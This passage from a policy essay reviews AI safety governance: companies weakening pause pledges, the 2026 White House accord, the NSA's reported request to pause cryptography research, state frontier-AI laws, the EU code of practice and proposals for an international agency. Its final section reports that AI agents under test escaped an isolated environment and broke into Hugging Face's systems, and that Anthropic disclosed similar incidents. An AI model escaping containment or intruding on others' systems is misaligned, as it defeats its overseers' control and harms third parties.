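A change of one step means little because the experts choose their own weights, and the differences between companies are more informative. xAI is one of METR's twelve companies with a framework, but the index found nothing in that framework that links crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model. At OpenAI, leaders can override the group that advises them on safety. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who besides senior executives could stop a release. Publishing a framework counts as adoption, but these gaps make it hard to predict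 whether a company would follow its framework if a model turned out to be dangerous.

The Seoul summit may also have had little to do with the later improvements. The institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, since they need similar documents to comply with state laws and the European Union's code of practice.

### Taking back a promise to pause

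A company can rewrite its own framework without anyone's consent, whereas an amendment to SOLAS needs a two-thirds vote. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges, and that some of the four companies had made pausing depend on what competitors do.

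The argument for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone loses money and influence, while less careful rivals build the dangerous AI model anyway. Conditional promises often worked in Han and colleagues' model, but the teams in it could detect and punish every breach.

The institute's reviewers called the change a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks generally. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now planned to release systems even when the systems were demonstrably unsafe. A conditional pledge can also be unlikely to take effect. If a company will pause only if five rivals do, and each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of pausing, all five would pause only about a third of the time. The pledge restrains the company even less if the company itself judges whether the condition holds.

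Anthropic's grade for its framework rose after it dropped its pledge to pause. The reviewers credited it with a comparatively detailed framework and a promise of outside audits, but told it to restore the pledge. Their individual grades are confidential, so it isn't clear how they weighed the dropped pledge against these strengths. A regulator who looked only at the grade would not know that Anthropic had dropped its most demanding commitment.

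### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves open the possibility that governments might later make the measures law.

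AI Central's critical commentary *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four controls and had publicly demanded stricter rules. AI Central suspects that the companies want to shape a future law that would burden smaller competitors. If the signatories already had the controls, the accord required very little of them. But the claim that nothing would change is too strong, because in July the Future of Life Institute had found that frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. It had advised Google DeepMind to add an independent audit and Meta to establish auditing mechanisms.

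The original accord had no deadlines, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies set some on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Outsiders should be able to learn easily whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge the audit, particularly because the company chooses the auditor, as a shipowner can choose a classification society.

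In July, a non-profit gave Google and Meta advice on audits. Within three months, in the autumn, the White House asked for something similar, and both companies agreed to hire auditors. The White House's standing as an issuing body may have helped, but a president can also offer or withhold regulation and government business. The companies' circumstances had also changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their own AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows whether they were already planning to hire auditors.

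### The request to pause cryptography research

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, has more power and technical expertise than most issuing bodies. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption.

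On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, and that it wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a day later neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

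The two companies responded to the wider alarm in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The statement does not mention the request to pause, but it bears on each thing the agency reportedly or publicly asked for:

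| What the NSA asked for | What the companies announced |
|---|---|
| A pause in cryptography research | No pause, and an argument against slowing legitimate research |
| A small team for further work, coordinating with the agency | Restricted access to the findings, and close consultation with the government |
| A faster move to newer encryption that these weaknesses do not affect | Their own systems to move by mid-2027, instead of several years from now |

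They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies were most definite about the measure that protects their own systems. They also defended continuing the research on safety grounds, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the encryption, and that a pause in America would not stop researchers elsewhere from finding the same weakness. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work from the companies. The disagreement is partly about whether attackers are more likely to steal such a discovery or make it themselves. If the companies are right about this, refusing to pause could be the safer choice.

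It is still uncertain whether the companies refused to pause. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (AFP, in Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that the statement appeared to confirm that tests were continuing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause and that it was unclear whether all had done so. A company might have stopped for several weeks and then resumed, or stopped some projects and continued others.

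Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether AI companies follow safety recommendations, because the companies keep their methods and the timing of their discoveries secret. The 1974 pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments was easier to monitor because biologists' careers depended on publishing.

Even if the companies did pause, their motive would be unclear. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that expects such a review of its next model has reason to follow the agency's advice even if it disagrees. A confirmed refusal would be more informative, because it would show that expertise and power together are sometimes not enough to get a recommendation adopted. But it would still be only one decision on one subject, made by companies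 that knew a great deal about the research themselves.

The government used the new accord to put pressure on the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical that they act responsibly "as they committed" in the accord (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). A promise with no legal force can at least make it more embarrassing for a company to refuse a later request.

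### Which explanation fits best

Cost fits more of this record than the other explanations do. Every company that signed the 2023 commitments advertised its models' capabilities, while four leading developers weakened the promise that could have forced them to stop work. The missing bug bounties and safety frameworks are exceptions. Half of the signatories had no bug bounty to show, although bounties are cheap for a large company. Nobody has measured what each request would cost each company, and the fact that companies avoided a measure doesn't show that it was expensive.

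Specific wording seems to help outsiders judge companies more than it makes companies comply. The request for a programme to detect insider threats is fairly specific, but only one company showed that it had one. The dates added to the accord will provide another test, because anyone will be able to count the auditors in January.

Verification probably matters, but this evidence can't show how much. Researchers can't measure compliance with promises that nobody can check, so they can't compare it with compliance with promises that are easy to check. Wang and colleagues' low score for protecting model weights could mean that companies have poor security or that they keep their security measures secret.

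The effect of the issuing body is even harder to isolate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the top three companies in both the scores for the 2023 commitments and the Future of Life Institute's grades, so a company's own habits seem to matter regardless of who makes the request. The requests also overlap, so a company may publish one framework to keep its Seoul promise, prepare for a law and answer its critics.

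There are also too few companies for a good comparison. The index's reviewers found only nine developers to grade. Suppose a government made a request to 12 developers and 9 complied, while a non-profit made the same request to 12 others and 6 complied. If the issuer's name made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 40 percent of the time.

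## How AI safety recommendations have entered law and international agreements

In 2023, no American law required an AI company to publish a safety framework. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish one, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The leading companies had already written the first frameworks themselves, so legislators were largely making existing practice compulsory, as Parliament did with Trinity House's steering rules.

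### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required much more than a published framework. Developers would have needed safety measures before training began, a way to shut down a dangerous model, and outside auditors, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and did not consider whether they were used in risky settings.

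Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The report came out in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included some of its recommendations. The bill became law on 29 September 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

The expert group's standing may have given Newsom a reason to sign the second bill, SB 53, but he might have signed an equally mild bill without the group. The same senator had sent him both bills, and SB 53 was much milder than the first. The experts had stressed disclosure, incident reporting and independent evaluation. SB 53 requires the first two, but legislators removed a clause on independent audits to satisfy opponents. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which the main duties begin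 from $100 million to $500 million.

### What the three state laws require

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does if so. All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

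| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

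If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, the deadline is 24 hours in all three states. Companies must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended law, acknowledges that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice", but says that some developers still disclosed too little. The law therefore requires more change from those developers than from the ones already following the practice.

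Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the March amendment cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to a tenth of those amounts, and adopted California's revenue threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

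As with the boiler code, companies benefit from having one set of rules instead of several. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers put the states' combined share of the American AI market at roughly 40 percent. But a common standard is not necessarily strict. New York brought its law closer to California's partly by cutting its penalties.

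Illinois went further than the other two by requiring audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and Latham & Watkins warns in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that few firms will have both the technical knowledge and the independence the law requires.

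The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company could pass with a weak framework. A company can also weaken a strong framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These laws would not have stopped a company from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

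Britain's load-line law of 1876 had the same gap, because it let shipowners choose where to put the mark. Parliament closed it only in 1890, after experts had worked out how to place the line. The AI laws might develop the same way if somebody works out which risk thresholds and precautions are adequate.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.002 percent of revenue. If the state detected half of all violations, the expected penalty would be $500,000, which would outweigh only savings smaller than that. Bad publicity from a lawsuit could cost far more than the penalty and might be the main reason to comply.

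### A legal defence for following a framework

Some states reward companies for following voluntary guidance instead of requiring them to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It covers how organisations can identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems.

Texas gave NIST's guidance on generative AI some legal weight. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a few uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage suicide or crime. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the NIST guidance or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, originally included a similar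 defence, but legislators postponed the act before it took effect.

The value of the Texas defence for substantial compliance with NIST's framework depends on the penalties a company expects to avoid. The highest penalty for a single violation is $200,000, so a company that sees a 5 percent chance of paying it once should value the defence at about $10,000. That would not pay for much safety work, although a company that fears hundreds of violations would value the defence more. The framework also sets no threshold for compliance, so a court would have to decide what counts as substantial.

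Legislators can use a foreign text in the same way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met that condition by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements. This would have encouraged companies to adopt the European rules, but it would also have prevented people harmed by a model from suing some developers.

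### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to fulfil them. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and almost 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in the consultation. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and requires a safety framework.

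Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Others have the same legal duties but must convince the AI Office that their own methods are adequate. Signing therefore reduces effort and uncertainty, and the Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta had joined the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, and it later signed the White House accord. Of these four texts, the code is the only one that a regulator would use to judge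 Meta's compliance with a law. One refusal can't show that enforcement deters companies from signing, and xAI's partial signature suggests that the chapters on copyright and transparency were a greater obstacle for some.

The Act's duties began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, testing models, ordering corrections and imposing fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

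The European Commission's AI Office has made its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Some of these companies may not have broken the law, because developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

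Such requests come before any formal proceedings, so it is too early to judge how strict the Commission will be. Soares reports that campaigners expect the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price". If the Commission is lenient with American developers after such threats, Drezner's emphasis on large markets would explain that leniency better than any weakness in the code.

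### International texts and talks

Several international bodies have also issued texts on AI safety or set up panels to study it, but only one of the texts is a treaty.

| Text or body | Who is behind it | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | The G7 governments and the European Union | None | Companies report on it to the OECD |
| International AI Safety Report | Nearly 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | None | Second edition published in February 2026 |
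| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly, which appointed 40 experts | None | Members appointed in February 2026 |
| Framework Convention on AI | The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, and other countries that took part | Binding on states that ratify it, once enough have | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| "Manchester Compact" | Britain, which wants the G20 to agree on it | None yet | Proposed in November 2026 |
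| US-China talks on AI | The two governments | No published agreement on limits | Dialogue announced in September 2026 |

The Hiroshima code's recommendations for developers include testing their models, reporting incidents and protecting model weights. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, created a questionnaire about how companies apply the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round in 2025, and the OECD published their answers without checking them. Answering was voluntary, so these organisations had probably done more to apply the code than the companies that didn't take part.

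The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, summarises research on what AI can do and what could go wrong. It makes no policy recommendations by design, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used it to explain the risks of frontier models and the dilemma of whether to act before the evidence is clear. This is the kind of influence that Haas describes, although the committee may have cited the report only to support a bill it already favoured.

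The UN's scientific panel on AI will assess evidence instead of recommending rules. The General Assembly agreed on the panel's terms in August 2025, but the United States voted against appointing its members. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so their conclusions do not commit any government.

The Council of Europe's convention has the strongest legal form but requires fairly little of AI developers. It mainly covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments can choose how to apply it to private companies, and it excludes national defence. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, which it did not have by the end of 2025.

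Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. As chair of the G20 in 2027, Britain can put the subject on the agenda but can't make the other members agree.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Axios. The two presidents met again in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Like the nuclear notification treaty of 1986, the incident channel requires little of governments until an accident happens. Nobody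 outside the two governments can yet tell whether they use the channel.

International efforts to govern AI also compete. Britain prefers the G20. The United States has opposed the UN panel but talks to China directly. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Chinese and British academics, argues for a system centred on the UN and notes that China has proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. If companies and states mainly need a focal point, these efforts may weaken one another.

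### Proposals for an AI agency

Many researchers think voluntary texts will not be enough and want to copy an agency from another industry. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) borrow from the International Maritime Organization, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

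Under one proposal, governments would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for how countries regulate AI. It would certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would have to license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether it did so properly. Other members would ban imports of goods from an uncertified country if their supply chain used AI. They could also refuse to sell that country specialised AI chips.

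Suppose a country earns $2 billion a year by attracting developers who want to avoid regulation, and exports goods worth $50 billion to certified countries. If the import ban blocked a tenth of those exports, the country would lose $5 billion and would be better off seeking certification. The FAA put similar pressure on Mexico by downgrading its aviation regulator.

The plan depends on the large markets joining first, because a ban by small countries would cost an uncertified country little. A large economy might also accept the loss, as the European Union did when it kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. As more companies use AI for routine work, it will be hard to tell which goods have no AI in their supply chain, so a ban on chips would be easier to apply.

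Other researchers would regulate the models directly. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review several proposals and recommend a treaty. It would require developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computation to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Some of the proposals reviewed in the paper would go further and allow only a joint international laboratory to build the most powerful models.

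These proposals would affect many more developers than existing law does. Their thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, whereas the three American states' laws start at 10²⁶. A treaty that used the lowest proposed threshold, 100,000 times lower than the states', would require most governments to go far beyond anything they have accepted so far.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is another popular model for AI governance because it inspects nuclear plants and tracks dangerous material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because policies that failed for nuclear weapons or would not work for AI are also instructive.

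### Objections to the comparison

AI changes faster than ships or reactors do. Legal thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, but a company can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that normally needs 10²⁶ training operations but might need only 10²⁴, well below the American threshold, with enough extra computation during use.

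Governments can revise thresholds, and the European Commission can already consider other signs of capability. California's technology department must suggest updates every year, although only the legislature can make them. Some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite want revisions every couple of months, but amendments to shipping rules usually take 18 to 24 months, even with tacit acceptance. To allow such frequent revisions, a treaty on AI would have to let a technical committee change the thresholds without a new vote by governments, which SOLAS, the maritime safety treaty, does not allow for its codes.

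There are very few frontier developers, and most are in the United States or China. A small group is easier to watch, as when 13 passenger lines agreed on Atlantic lanes and could see whether their rivals kept to them. A treaty among 160 countries may seem pointless if two governments could settle the matter, or if either could block it, but other countries also have some influence over the developers because they buy the models, host data centres and make parts of the equipment that chip factories need.

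Military rivalry makes international agreements harder to reach. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take control of dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in America's lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. An AI treaty might fail for similar reasons if China thought it would lock in an American lead or the United States thought it would give that lead away.

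Trager and colleagues avoid part of this problem by covering only civilian AI, much as the nuclear notification treaty left out weapons. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate for AI because one general-purpose model can both write business software and look for weaknesses in a foreign network. The two governments could still share some safety methods. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, found that past nuclear cooperation needed more trust when the technology was complex, since explaining a safety device could expose secrets about the weapon it protected.

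Inspectors also need something to measure. A surveyor can check a ship's load line with a ruler, but a small change in the wording of a test can alter an AI model's score considerably. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers disagree about what a high score means, including whether a model that answers hard biology questions would help an amateur make a weapon.

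Shipping regulators also started with a crude measure, the three-inch rule of 1835, which took decades to replace. But everyone could see that a ship with its deck near the waterline was in danger, whereas an AI developer may not know which test would reveal a dangerous model. AI regulators could instead inspect how a company manages risk, as shipping regulators do under the ISM Code. Shipping companies' experience suggests this would bring some real improvements but also a lot of paperwork.

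The last objection is that AI has no equivalent of port inspection. Port inspectors can make up for a lax flag state, but a model is a file that a company can run anywhere.

The European AI Office is the closest equivalent to a port inspector, because it can test a foreign company's model and order the company to withdraw it from the European market. Cloud companies could also check who uses large amounts of computing power. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable government determined to evade it.

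Inspection at the point of sale also comes too late for some dangers, because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. The EU's AI Act applies to much internal use, but Ansari notes that it is unclear how regulators would enforce it there.

### After the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed similar incidents involving its own models. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

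These incidents had less influence on the laws than their timing suggests. The governor of Illinois signed the state's law on 6 July, 15 days before OpenAI announced the break-in, and California and New York had acted months earlier. In 2024, the EU had already set the August date for enforcement to begin.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and not specific to AI. One reason for relying on them may be that SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially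 increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the July break-in, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it. Legislators had narrowed the definition in 2025 to meet opponents' objections.

The suit asks for $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to reach $1 million. The other demands could cost OpenAI more. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found. No court has ruled yet.

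Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. If a court agrees, a company's voluntary safety promises could have legal consequences in California, even though no AI law requires companies to make those promises. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully or make fewer of them.

Other official responses since July have been less forceful. The White House accord, which followed in September, has no legal force. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Soares reports that some members of Congress want developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required this.

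Earlier disasters led to binding rules at very different speeds:

| Event | An early binding rule that followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic, April 1912 | American law on radio watches | 3 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Treaty on notifying other countries | 6 months |
| Dover Strait wrecks, from January 1971 | British law on traffic lanes | 20 months |
| Scandinavian Star, April 1990 | ISM Code becomes compulsory | 8 years |
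| AI break-in, July 2026 | None known by early December | More than 4 months so far |

Four and a half months is too short to conclude that the AI incidents will change nothing. But unlike the other events in the table, they killed no one. The Washington air collision suggests that deaths can make a large difference, since Congress moved towards requiring ADS-B In receivers only afterwards.

The rules adopted fastest after past disasters were also cheap and easy to draft. A comparable step for AI would be to make companies report break-ins by their own models even when nobody gets hurt. California already has an office that receives incident reports, and New York and Illinois are setting up their own, so legislators would mainly have to widen the definition of an incident. Requiring developers to stop tests until they can contain their models would cost the companies much more, and nothing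 in the response so far suggests that governments are close to doing this.
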